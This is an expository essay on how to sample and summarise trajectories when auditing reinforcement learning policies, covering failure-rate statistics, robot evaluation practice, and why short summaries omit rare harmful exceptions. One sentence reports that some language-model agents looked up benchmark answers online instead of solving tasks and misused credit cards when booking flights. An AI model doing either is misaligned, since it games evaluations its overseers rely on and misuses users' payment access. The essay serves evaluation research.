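# Representative and Edge-Case Trajectories in the Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Policies

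## Trajectories, audits and what an auditor may want to know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to train agents that play Go and Atari games, control robots and drive simulated cars, and more recently to train language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In most current agents, this rule is encoded in the weights of a large neural network and can't simply be read off, so people who have to judge the policy watch it act.

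A reinforcement learning policy can produce far more behaviour than anyone has time to watch. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of several sensors. Even an experienced driver has never encountered or thought about many of the possible combinations. An auditor (here anyone who must judge the policy, whether developer, buyer or regulator) works from a sample of its behaviour, and what the auditor can justifiably conclude depends on how that sample was obtained.

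### From a policy to a distribution over trajectories

For a robot that carries loads through a warehouse, a *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the robot is, what it holds, and where the shelves and people are. The robot's cameras usually give it only an *observation*, a partial view of the state. An *action* is anything the robot can do next, such as turning or braking. Its policy, written π, may be deterministic, assigning one action to each state, or stochastic, assigning each action a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. These definitions follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening lesson of an introductory course on reinforcement learning.

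The agent receives a *reward* after each action, a number that scores what just happened. It trains to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a constant factor for every step of delay, so a delivery now counts for more than one in an hour. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the agent's policy from then on. With a fallen box ahead, braking might have an action value of 9 and driving on a value of 2. The agent has only estimates of these values, and they can be wrong. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes how Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates the old estimate after each step by moving it toward the reward just received plus the highest current estimate for the next state.

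A *trajectory* is one run of the policy, the sequence of states it met and actions it took: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. "Episode" and "rollout" mean the same thing. Chance can enter at the start, because the first state comes from a distribution of possible starts. It can enter whenever a stochastic policy picks an action, and again whenever the environment responds, since a wheel may or may not slip. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of all these:

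P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here τ is the trajectory, ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀, each π term is the probability that the policy picks that action, and each P term is the probability that the environment then moves to that next state. The policy determines only the π terms. The same policy produces a different distribution of trajectories if the starting states change or the floor is more slippery, so its failure rate is defined only relative to a stated set of conditions. The conditions that matter most are usually those of real use, and the *deployment distribution* is the distribution of situations and trajectories under those conditions.

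*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) shows how much test conditions can change a robot policy's measured success rate. A policy called DreamZero completed 13.1% of its tasks when each task began from whatever scene the previous one had left on the table, and 31.6% in a conventional suite in which people reset the scene every time. Neither figure is DreamZero's success rate under all conditions, and the gap between them does not measure the effect of the starting scenes alone, because the tasks and graders also differed.

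### The warehouse example

Almost any figure an auditor might report is an average over this distribution. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* writes it as

f(π) = E[f(τ)],

where f(τ) is a score for a single trajectory and E denotes the average over all trajectories, each weighted by its probability. If the score is the return, the result is the expected return. If the score is 1 when the trajectory ends in a defined failure and 0 when it does not, the same formula gives the *failure probability*, the chance that an episode drawn from the stated distribution fails. One can also do the averaging in two steps: find the failure probability from each kind of start, then weight each by how often that start occurs.

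Suppose the warehouse robot fails when it drops its load or hits something, and that its episodes begin in one of three ways. In start A the aisle is clear, in B something partly blocks it, and in C something partly blocks it and the floor is wet. (Nothing depends on these details, only on the numbers.)

| Kind of start | Share of episodes | Chance of failure from this start | Contribution to the overall rate | Share of all failures |
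|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.9% | 0 | 0 | none |
| B | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | one sixth |
| C | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0005 | five sixths |

The overall failure probability is

0.989 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0 + 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006.

Out of 10,000 episodes, we expect 9,890 A starts, 100 B starts and 10 C starts. On average, one B start and five C starts end in failure. C starts are ten times rarer than B starts but fifty times as likely to fail, so they account for five sixths of the expected failures despite being only one episode in a thousand.

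A real auditor does not have this table. The example assumes the numbers are known so that readers can compare what a given way of choosing episodes would find with what is true. It leaves open whether a better robot could do anything about C. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem in *Policy Validation*, even the optimal policy collides from some starts, because too few seconds remain and the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough. A high failure rate from one kind of start shows where the danger is, but does not by itself show that the policy is at fault.

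### Four audit questions

An auditor may want to know how well the policy does on average, how often it fails, whether a particular kind of failure exists, or whether a person can predict what the policy will do. A sample of trajectories that answers one of these questions well can be nearly useless for another, but people group them all as "testing the agent".

Evaluations usually aim to measure average performance. The standard method, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) call vanilla Monte Carlo in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, is to run the policy on randomly drawn episodes and average the results. The sample has to contain each kind of situation about as often as it occurs in use, but it need not be very large if returns stay within narrow bounds. The evaluator also has to decide what to average. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives the example of two robots, one that completes 90%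 of a task and one that stands frozen throughout, which both have a success rate of zero. The choice of measure can even change which policy ranks higher. In the conventional suite of Sandhu and colleagues, the policy GR00T N1.7 made more progress on its tasks than its predecessor N1.6 (43.9% against 34.3%) but finished fewer of them (10% against 12.5%). With 40 trials each, the difference in tasks finished is a single success, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

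The failure rate is also an average, so in principle the auditor could estimate it from the same random episodes, but the estimate has to be more precise. An error of 0.001 hardly matters in an average score, but it is larger than the warehouse robot's failure probability. Uesato and colleagues therefore define the task, which they call risk estimation, by relative accuracy, meaning that the estimate should with high probability lie within a chosen factor of the true rate. Their example is a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company has to distinguish a rate just below one accident per 100 million miles from a rate just above it, and this takes more random episodes the rarer the failure is. The auditor can use fewer episodes by deliberately oversampling dangerous situations and then weighting the results to correct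 for this when computing the rate.

An auditor who only wants to know whether a failure exists does not need to weight the sampled trajectories. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls this task falsification, which means finding one sequence of disturbances in the environment that makes the system break a stated safety rule. One example is enough, however improbable, so the ideal sample is as lopsided as possible. Uesato and colleagues observe that a tester who knew which start was most likely to produce a failure would do best to run it over and over. The resulting failures are real, but their number does not show how often the policy fails in use. A search that finds no failure is also weaker evidence than a search that finds one, since a failure may lie where the tester did not look. Formal verification,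 which reasons mathematically about every possible execution, can in principle prove that no failure exists, but Corso and colleagues note that it often has difficulty scaling to large problems.

Uesato and colleagues let the tester set the starting conditions but not control any later randomness in the agent or the world. Under those rules, the warehouse robot gets through half the time from a C start, so one clean run from a suspect start proves little. Corso and colleagues describe a tester who works in a simulator and chooses the disturbances at every step. That tester can force very unlikely events, and a collision that requires ten of them in a row may not be worth fixing. So, between finding whether any failure exists and estimating how often failures occur, their survey includes the task of finding the *most likely* failure, which is the most probable trajectory that breaks the rule.

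Prediction is a different sort of question because the answer depends on a person as well as on the policy. Someone who will work beside the warehouse robot, or decide how much to leave to it, wants to know what it will do when the aisle is blocked. Amir and colleagues propose giving such a person a policy summary, a short account of the policy's behaviour as a whole. They define the problem as choosing, given a simulator of the agent, k pairs of a state and the action the agent takes there, where k reflects the viewer's limited time and effort. One test they suggest is asking people what the agent would do in situations the summary did not include. A random sample is a poor choice of summary because the viewer would learn the same thing about clear aisles from 98.9% of the warehouse robot's episodes. The better choice depends on the viewer's purpose. Amir and colleagues expect that a person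 looking for an agent's blind spots needs to see states where the decision has large consequences, while a person choosing between two agents needs to see states where the two act differently.

Such a summary also differs from most of what is called explanation. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanations by whether they concern the whole policy, one particular sequence of events, or one action in one situation. A listener may hear a correct account of why the robot braked at 10:42 and still be unable to say what the robot will do tomorrow.

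### Choosing what to run and choosing what to look at

Every audit involves two selections. Somebody decides which episodes to run, and then which of the recorded episodes a *reviewer*, the person or language model that draws the conclusions, will look at. The second selection cannot fill gaps in the first. If nobody ran the robot on a wet floor, the recordings will not contain a C start, however they are sorted. But a poor second selection can spoil a sound first one. If a reviewer sees only the ten lowest-scoring episodes from a representative sample of ten thousand random ones, the reviewer may easily mistake those ten for the robot's ordinary behavior.

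The two selections also draw on different resources. With physical robots, running the episodes takes the most time and labor. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) explains that few trials can run in parallel and that a person often has to log each outcome by hand and reset the scene. Sandhu and colleagues measured 14.8 episodes an hour at one robot station under the conventional procedure, with about four hours of active human work per hundred episodes. At that pace, 10,000 episodes take some 676 hours, or four weeks around the clock. Unsurprisingly, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that published evaluations usually run fewer than 15 trials per task, which they warn can hide critical failure modes. Sandhu and colleagues reached 23 episodes an hour and cut the human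 work to five minutes per hundred episodes by dropping the resets and having a model do the grading. Simulation takes even less time and labor, but simulated cameras and physics differ from real ones, so an episode that goes well in the simulator is only indirect evidence about the warehouse.

For language-model agents, by contrast, collecting runs can be easier than reading them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs on tasks such as coding and customer service for about $40,000, or less than two dollars a run. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 139,000 hours to read them all, or roughly seventy working years. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to help inspect the logs and found previously unreported behaviour. Some agents searched for the benchmark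 online instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights.

Using a model to review episodes saves human effort but sacrifices some accuracy. The automatic grader of Sandhu and colleagues agreed with human graders on 90.7% of 1,454 yes-or-no judgements about whether the robot had completed a given step, and its errors leaned toward crediting steps the robot had not completed. It was still accurate enough for ranking, since the ranking scores based on its grades had a correlation of 0.94 with average progress in the human-graded suite across five policies. It would not be accurate enough to count failures that happen six times in 10,000 episodes, because a reviewer that gets even one episode in a hundred wrong would make about a hundred mistakes in those 10,000 episodes, obscuring the six real failures.

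## Representative samples: random episodes from a stated distribution

Many published success rates come from some form of random sampling, and people often call the sampled episodes representative without saying what distribution they represent.

### Representative of what

A sample is representative of a distribution when each trajectory is an independent random draw from that distribution, so that each kind of episode appears about as often in the sample as in the distribution. Calling a sample representative means little without naming the distribution, which could be that of training, testing, or deployment. A sample that matches one of these may match another badly.

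*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tested robot-arm policies at Toyota Research Institute on kitchen and similar tasks. The policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from reward, but the statistics of testing are the same. In simulation, the team drew new initial conditions from the distribution behind the training data, then ran separate trials with altered lighting, textures and cameras. A general-purpose policy, tuned to each task, did measurably better than a single-task policy on 3 of 16 tasks under the familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 under the altered, harsher ones. But when the task was to turn a cup upside down, the tuned policy left the robot in its starting pose in 89 of 200 runs under the familiar conditions, a fault the team did not see under the altered ones.

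The team aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, because comparisons are most informative there, and did not intend either set of trials to match real kitchens. It notes that a wider range of starting conditions can easily change the absolute success rate, so the reported rates are representative only of the conditions tested.

"Representative" also differs from "typical", which usually means the median episode or the one most like the others. The typical warehouse episode is an uneventful trip down a clear aisle. A thousand typical episodes would all look like that, but a thousand random ones contain on average ten B starts and one C start. The most probable trajectory may not be typical either. If the robot's wheels have a 1% chance of slipping at each of 500 steps, the single most probable sequence has no slips, but most episodes have around five and fewer than 1%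 have none.

### The case for drawing at random

The average score over random episodes is unbiased for any policy. If many auditors each ran 100 episodes, their averages would centre on the true value. The likely size of the error is the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n for n episodes. It depends on how much the scores vary and how many episodes are run, but not on how many states the world has. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for success rates between 25% and 75% and 36 or more trials: the 95% confidence interval is about the observed rate plus or minus 1/√n. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) A hundred random episodes are therefore enough to estimate such a rate to within about ten percentage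 points, whether the policy controls a robot in one aisle or a car in a whole city.

Random sampling also requires no theory of how the policy fails. An auditor who searches for failures finds only the kinds that the search can detect. In 100 random episodes, any fault that affects 3% of episodes has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, even if nobody suspected it, though the auditor may still fail to recognise it.

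Random sampling also limits the auditor's discretion. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) compared two shirt-folding policies that succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both succeeded every time from three of the five starting conditions and mostly failed from another. An evaluator who happened to give one policy the easy starts and the other the hard ones could have reported a large difference where there was little or none. Drawing the starting conditions at random in advance removes this freedom, but the evaluator still has others, such as deciding what counts as success. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the episode a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria beforehand and hiding from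 the evaluator which policy is running.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the auditor runs n random episodes and sees no failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean record unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out every p under which it would happen less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives

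p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean episodes give an upper bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The bound does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below 3/n, because that claim would also require a prior belief about p.

For the warehouse robot, 100 random episodes have a 9.5% chance of including a C start (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and a 5.8% chance of including any failure (1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰). About 94 in 100 audits of this size will therefore record no failures. The auditor can then justifiably claim that the failure probability is below 3%, which is a true bound but fifty times the actual rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.9994), or about 5,000 episodes. At the 14.8 episodes an hour that Sandhu and colleagues measured under the conventional procedure, this would take two weeks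 of continuous running.

The bound widens if the auditor decides which event to bound after looking at the results. Suppose the auditor wants an upper limit on the probability of every kind of failure that did not appear in the recordings. When there are many possible kinds, a few fairly common ones may be missing by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) corrects for this by changing the bound to ln(M/0.05)/n, where M is the number of possible kinds. This is about 6/n for 20 kinds and 10/n for 1,000, so a long list of kinds widens the bound only modestly, but someone has to write the list before seeing the data.

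When failures are few but not zero, the ordinary interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable. In an example in *Policy Validation*, 10,000 simulated aircraft encounters produced three collisions, and the ordinary interval for the collision probability ran from −0.00004 to 0.00064, even though a probability can't be negative. With no collisions, the estimated standard error would have been zero and the interval would have been a single point at zero, wrongly implying that 10,000 clean runs prove perfect safety. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals for rates near 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures by including every failure probability that would not make the observed count too unlikely. For three collisions in 10,000, it runs from about 0.00006 to 0.00088,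 so the upper limit is about fourteen times the lower.

### Why small probabilities need so many episodes

That width comes from the relative error. Score each episode 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p to express it as a share of the true rate gives

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pn)).

As p shrinks, the absolute error shrinks more slowly than p does, so the ratio of the error to p grows without limit. In the aircraft example, this ratio is 0.578 after 10,000 runs, so the standard error is still more than half the estimate.

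| True failure probability | Episodes needed for a standard error of one tenth of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.0006 (warehouse robot) | about 167,000 |

At 14.8 episodes an hour, the last row would occupy one robot station for more than fifteen months.

In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) set a stricter standard by requiring the estimate to lie within a fraction ε of the true p with probability at least 1 − α. They derive a sufficient sample size of (1 − p)/(ε²pα) from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. Estimating p for the warehouse robot to within 10% with 95% confidence would take 3.3 million episodes by this formula. Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst case, so it overstates how many episodes are needed. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 640,000, but both figures grow in proportion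 to 1/p.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate in any single audit. If the true failure rate is 0.06%, an auditor who runs 100 episodes can report 0, 1% or 2%, but never 0.06%. Most audits would report zero and a few would report 1% or more, and these results equal the true rate only when averaged across all possible audits. Importance sampling, the oversampling and reweighting mentioned earlier, can reduce the number of episodes needed for an accurate estimate.

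### When the distribution is unknown or changing

The auditor does not need to write the distribution down. Snyder and colleagues assume only that the evaluator can draw independent starts from it. Once the warehouse robot is at work, the auditor can get a representative sample of its deployment distribution by picking recorded episodes at random from the logs, without knowing how often floors get wet. Before deployment there are no such logs, so somebody has to guess the distribution.

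A wrong guess about the share of each kind of start can matter more than sampling error. If C starts make up 0.5% of real episodes rather than 0.1%, the failure probability is about 0.0026, more than four times the original figure. Ten million simulated episodes with the old share would still give a very narrow confidence interval around 0.0006, because the interval accounts only for sampling error. *Policy Validation* recommends repeating the evaluation under altered assumptions. Its collision-avoidance policy is based on the assumption that the aircraft can change its vertical speed by 1 metre per second every second. If the real limit is 0.25, the policy does badly from some starts because the aircraft takes longer to reach the necessary climb or descent rate. An auditor can also report the failure rate for each kind of start separately, so that a buyer with wetter floors can recalculate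 the overall rate with different shares.

Even a correct distribution can go out of date. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured 13 successes in 20 runs for one of their shirt-folding policies. After the lab was reorganised, they ran it 8 more times from the same starts, and it failed every time. If the chance of success had still been 65%, eight straight failures would happen in only about one in 4,400 sets of eight runs. Reusing the old starts made the change easy to see, since with new ones the team might have blamed harder starts. Fixed starts are therefore better for noticing that something has changed, although fresh random starts are better for estimating a rate.

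A harder problem is that people adapt to the policy, which changes the distribution of starts. Suppose warehouse workers learn that the robot steers around boxes and become careless about leaving them in the aisle. B starts rise from 1% of episodes to 5%, and the failure probability rises from 0.0006 to 0.001, even though the policy is unchanged. Recordings made before the robot arrived, or while an earlier version was running, no longer match conditions in the warehouse. No sample drawn before release can be fully representative in such a case, so the auditor can only sample during a limited release and again after people have had time to adjust.

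### Random states in place of random episodes

There are two ways to draw random states instead of random episodes, and both change what the sample represents. Evaluators may prefer states because one episode contains many of them and each takes less time to inspect.

Drawing from all conceivable states gives every combination of conditions equal weight, however rarely it occurs in use. If the auditor tests the four combinations of clear or blocked aisle and dry or wet floor equally often, a quarter of the tests are C starts, compared with one in a thousand in use. The measured failure rate is then almost 13%, more than 200 times the true rate. These tests may find real faults, but the 13% is not meaningful as a failure rate.

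Sampling states from recorded episodes avoids combinations that never occur, but it gives long episodes more weight than short ones. Suppose the warehouse robot's failures end an episode after 20 steps and other episodes last 200. Failed episodes make up 6 in 10,000 episodes but contain only 6 in 100,000 states, so a reviewer who samples a state is ten times less likely to draw from a failed episode than one who samples an episode.

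Steps from the same episode also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent steps. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial robot jobs, has the same problem between jobs, because each job starts in the state the previous one left. It concludes that statistics must treat the whole run as the unit, unless the analysis allows for the dependence between jobs. Under a standard formula for grouped data, ten runs of 50 jobs each, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same run, provide about as much information as 46 independent jobs. A rule-of-three bound computed from all 500 jobs would therefore be far too low.

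### How roboticists compare policies with few trials

Much robotics research uses far smaller samples than any of these. According to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a reported score is usually based on 20 to 30 physical trials. *Physical AI* points out that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials each, or 12 successes against 14, may differ only by chance. It also cites an audit of LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, which found that many claimed improvements were not statistically significant.

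The TRI team's study is among the more careful. It used 50 physical and usually 200 simulated runs for each combination of task, policy and conditions, with about 1,800 physical runs in all. For each physical starting setup, the team ran every policy in random order so that a change in the afternoon light, for example, would affect all of them about equally. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. The study reports the full range of plausible success rates for each policy, assuming beforehand that all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. These ranges apply only to the trained policies tested. They do not account for random variation between training runs, so they cannot show whether the same training method would do as well a second time.

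Recent work has concentrated on when an evaluator comparing two policies can stop running trials. A conventional test assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of trials beforehand. If the evaluator instead checks after every trial and stops as soon as the result looks significant, each check adds another chance of a false positive. When Snyder and colleagues simulated this use of a conventional test, the false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. Their own method, STEP, sets a maximum number of trials and spreads the 5% allowance over all of them. After each pair of trials, it compares the two success counts with boundaries computed in advance, and the evaluator either declares a winner or continues. On a towel-folding task where two policies succeeded 56% and 92% of the time over 50 trials each, STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23, depending on the maximum.

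Small differences in success rate still take many trials to detect. Snyder and colleagues also tested one policy on placing a carrot on a plate under two distributions, which differed only in how often other objects cluttered the scene. The policy succeeded 59% of the time with more clutter and 68% with less. After 100 trials under each distribution, no test could determine whether the clutter mattered. If those were the true rates, the evaluator would have to allow for about 500 trials under each to settle the question. The towel trials have a different weakness, because the 50 runs came from only five chosen starts, each repeated ten times. The runs are good evidence about those five starts but weaker evidence about the distribution the starts came from.

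*Beyond Binary Success* extends early stopping to trials scored with partial credit, using a method that works like a bet. The evaluator starts with a notional stake of 1 on the new policy. After each pair of trials, the stake grows if the new policy scored higher and shrinks if it scored lower. If the new policy is no better, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An evaluator who stops at 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate to at most 5%, however often they check the results. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

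Ranking many policies creates more chances for error, since seven policies make 21 pairs. Dividing the error allowance among the pairs controls this, but each comparison then needs more trials. AnyRank passes the allowance of a settled pair on to the undecided ones, which cut the number of physical trials by up to half. Badithela and colleagues applied it to RoboArena, a shared benchmark whose leaderboard always produces a complete ranking. With 5,106 evaluations of seven policies, AnyRank could identify the bottom two and their order, but could not separate the top five. The leaderboard's method ranked all seven, but several were in a different order than at 2,450 evaluations. AnyRank's caution seems right to me for rankings like this one, where average progress among the top five ranged only from 40% to 46%.

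All these methods assume independent trials. They are designed to show which policy has the higher average, so they do little to help an auditor worried about rare failures. Fifty runs without a failure support an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, a hundred times the warehouse robot's failure probability. Even if all 1,800 of the TRI team's physical runs had tested one policy on one task without a failure, the bound would be about 0.17%, still nearly three times that robot's failure probability.

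## How global summaries leave out local exceptions

Most people can't use even a sound random sample until someone condenses it. Few buyers or regulators will watch 5,000 episodes of a warehouse robot, so they will rely on a policy summary, also called a *global summary*. Such a summary can accurately describe nearly all of the policy's behavior and still omit the few situations in which the policy acts differently.

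### Four kinds of summary and what each one drops

The main kinds of global summary are an average score, a set of rules or clusters, a generated text, and a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. The next section covers summaries made of clips in which the choice of action matters most, because they work differently. In the examples below, the warehouse robot brakes for a partly blocked aisle when the floor is dry but drives on when it is wet, and the floor is dry in all A and B starts.

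Averaging removes information about where failures occur. The robot succeeds in 99.94% of episodes, and it would have the same score if every kind of start failed 0.06% of the time. A reader who has only the average can't tell whether the robot fails very rarely under all conditions or half the time on wet floors. The individual episodes can still show the difference, provided that someone recorded the state of the floor.

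For rules and clusters, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, propose an algorithm that answers questions such as "When will you uptilt?", which a user might ask about a policy that adjusts phone-mast antennas. A language model turns the question into a database query, which fetches every logged state in which the policy took that action. The algorithm then condenses these states:

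1. It replaces each measurement with a level, such as low or high.
2. It groups similar states using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. In each cluster, it ranks the distinct patterns of levels by frequency and keeps the commonest until they make up a chosen share θ of the cluster. It discards the rest.
4. It keeps only the features that have the same level in all the surviving patterns, and reports these as the condition for the action.

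Terra and colleagues also turn the conditions into rules that choose an action. When a condition appears under two actions, the rules favour the action the policy took more often.

An exception can be lost at any step. Two states that the policy treats differently may get the same levels, and then the more frequent action is used for both. Step 3 removes rare patterns on purpose. Suppose someone asks when the warehouse robot drives on, and the logs show that it did so in 989 A starts and one C start. If all 990 fall into one cluster, the C pattern is removed at any θ up to 99.9%, and the answer is "when the aisle is clear and the floor is dry". At 100% the C pattern is kept, but the aisle and floor levels then both vary within the cluster, so step 4 deletes them and the condition is empty. The answer would include the exception only if K-means put it in its own cluster.

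The empty condition is a problem in practice. Terra and colleagues compare their algorithm with an older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, which keeps all the data. The older method produced no explanation in two of the four test environments because every possible combination of levels had appeared in the logs under at least one action.

They also varied θ and measured how well the resulting rules reproduced the policy's logged actions. Their main measure is F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the rules rarely predict an action wrongly and rarely miss one.

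| Share of each cluster kept (θ) | Logged states that no rule covers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 53.3 |
| 50% | 8.1% | 53.0 |
| 70% | 3.7% | 54.4 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 52.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 42.6 |

Terra and colleagues chose 70% and interpreted the drop at 100% as a sign that infrequent patterns are most likely outliers. Step 4 could also explain the drop, because one odd pattern is enough to delete a feature from a condition. The rest of the column is more troubling for an auditor, because discarding up to 90% of each cluster lowers F1 by only about one point from the best setting. The score therefore gives almost no indication of whether the discarded patterns mattered.

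Missing exceptions are harder to notice in generated text. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a program describes every observation and action from 50 episodes in words, and the language model GPT-4-turbo condenses the descriptions into a summary. The researchers generate ten summaries and convert each into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They keep the summary fifth closest to the centre, because those near the centre tend to be general and those far from it more specific.

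A fault that affects one episode in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in those 50 episodes. If it does appear, it will be mentioned only if the program that writes the descriptions has a word for it and the language model includes it in a concise summary. If only one of the ten summaries mentions it, the researchers will probably keep a different one.

To evaluate the method, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students in reinforcement learning to watch videos of about two minutes and write their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the generated points, with half credit for partial matches. One generated point, that an agent frequently checks for walls, matched nothing that any of the students had seen. These are good results for the main patterns of behaviour, but two minutes of video will contain few rare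 events, so the students' summaries are a poor standard for judging how well the method captures exceptions.

The summaries seem to report exceptions unevenly. One agent, which had to find a key and unlock a door, failed in 7% of 500 episodes, but the excerpts that Admoni and colleagues print from its summary mention only effective and efficient behaviour. The summary for another agent, which dodges moving balls, noted erratic behaviour when the balls were close together, even though that agent succeeded in all 500 episodes.

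The remaining kind of summary is a *surrogate*, a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. Saulières counts 34 works that use one, and half of them use a decision tree, a series of questions about the state that ends in an action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey with the same title, describe the usual training method, in which the developer records the policy's action in each state it visits and fits the surrogate to predict those actions. A tree small enough to read contains few questions, and ordinary training chooses the ones that correct the most recorded examples. If the tree for the warehouse robot is limited to one question, that question will be whether the aisle is blocked. The tree will then predict the right action from every A and B start and the wrong one from every C start, which is one error in 1,000.

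Milani and colleagues add that such a model is based only on the states in the recorded runs and may fail in new situations. If the recordings contain no C start, the tree still predicts that the robot will brake there, and a reader cannot tell this guess from the predictions supported by evidence.

### What an agreement score can conceal

Researchers often judge rules and surrogates by their *fidelity*, which is how closely they match the policy. A common measure is average agreement over the states the policy visits:

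F = Σ d(s) × 1[the summary and the policy choose the same action in s].

Here d(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, and the last term is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the summary is wrong everywhere in some region of states and right everywhere else. If the region has probability m, then

F = 1 − m.

The score depends only on how often the policy enters the region. A score of F rules out a summary that is wrong throughout a region only if the region's probability is greater than 1 − F.

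The one-question tree is wrong for every start in C, but its accuracy over starts is still 99.9% because C has a probability of only 0.001. Those C starts produce five sixths of the robot's failures. A reader who believes the tree would expect C starts to fail 1% of the time, as B starts do, and would estimate the overall failure probability at 0.00011 instead of 0.0006.

Agreement over time steps can be even higher. If every episode lasts 200 steps and the tree is wrong only at the one step in each C episode where the robot drives on, agreement is 1 − 0.001/200, or 99.9995%.

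Published fidelity scores are well below these levels. Terra and colleagues' best rules for MountainCar, a simple control task, matched 93.7% of the logged actions. The other 6.3% could include a region 63 times as large as C.

They also let the rules control the car in place of the policy and scored the driving on a scale where −100 means failure. Rules that used five levels for each measurement matched 91.6% of the policy's actions and scored −68.8. Rules with six levels matched almost as many, 90.5%, but scored −81.7, while rules with two levels matched 87.9% and scored −69.7. Each score comes from ten episodes, so some of the difference may be chance, but agreement with the policy only loosely predicted how well the rules drove.

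An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting agreement separately for each kind of situation. The one-question tree would then score 100% for A and B and 0% for C. But someone first has to think of wet floors as a separate kind of situation and collect enough C starts to test.

### Why a short summary tends to miss harmful exceptions

These examples suggest a general argument with three premises:

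- A short summary has to merge states, treating many of them as one.
- Merging follows frequency, so common behaviour stays in and rare behaviour drops out.
- Harm does not follow frequency.

If all three are true, nobody can rely on a short summary to include the exceptions that do the most damage.

A summary has to merge states, because even twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations. Merging loses nothing if the policy treats the merged states alike. If a robot brakes for every obstacle within two metres, one sentence can accurately describe its behaviour in an enormous number of states. Every useful summary depends on regularities like this. But the auditor is trying to find out whether the regularity holds, and a summary built from visited states is evidence only about those states. People may also group situations differently from the policy. For example, a person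 may treat all blocked aisles as the same situation, but this robot behaves differently when the floor is wet.

The claim about frequency is the weakest of the three, because it describes a design choice. It is true of averages, of the threshold θ and of ordinary surrogates. A designer could organise the summary by consequence instead. VIPER, a method that Milani and colleagues describe, trains decision trees on states chosen by how critical they are, which it measures as

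V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the return expected from state s under the policy, and the second term is the value of the worst action available there. At a B start with a fallen box ahead, braking is worth 9 and driving on is worth 2. The robot brakes, so the state gets a weight of 9 − 2 = 7. In a clear aisle where the two actions are worth 10 and 9.5, the weight is only 0.5. Each visit to a B start therefore counts fourteen times as much as a visit to a clear aisle, which makes the tree much more likely to get B right.

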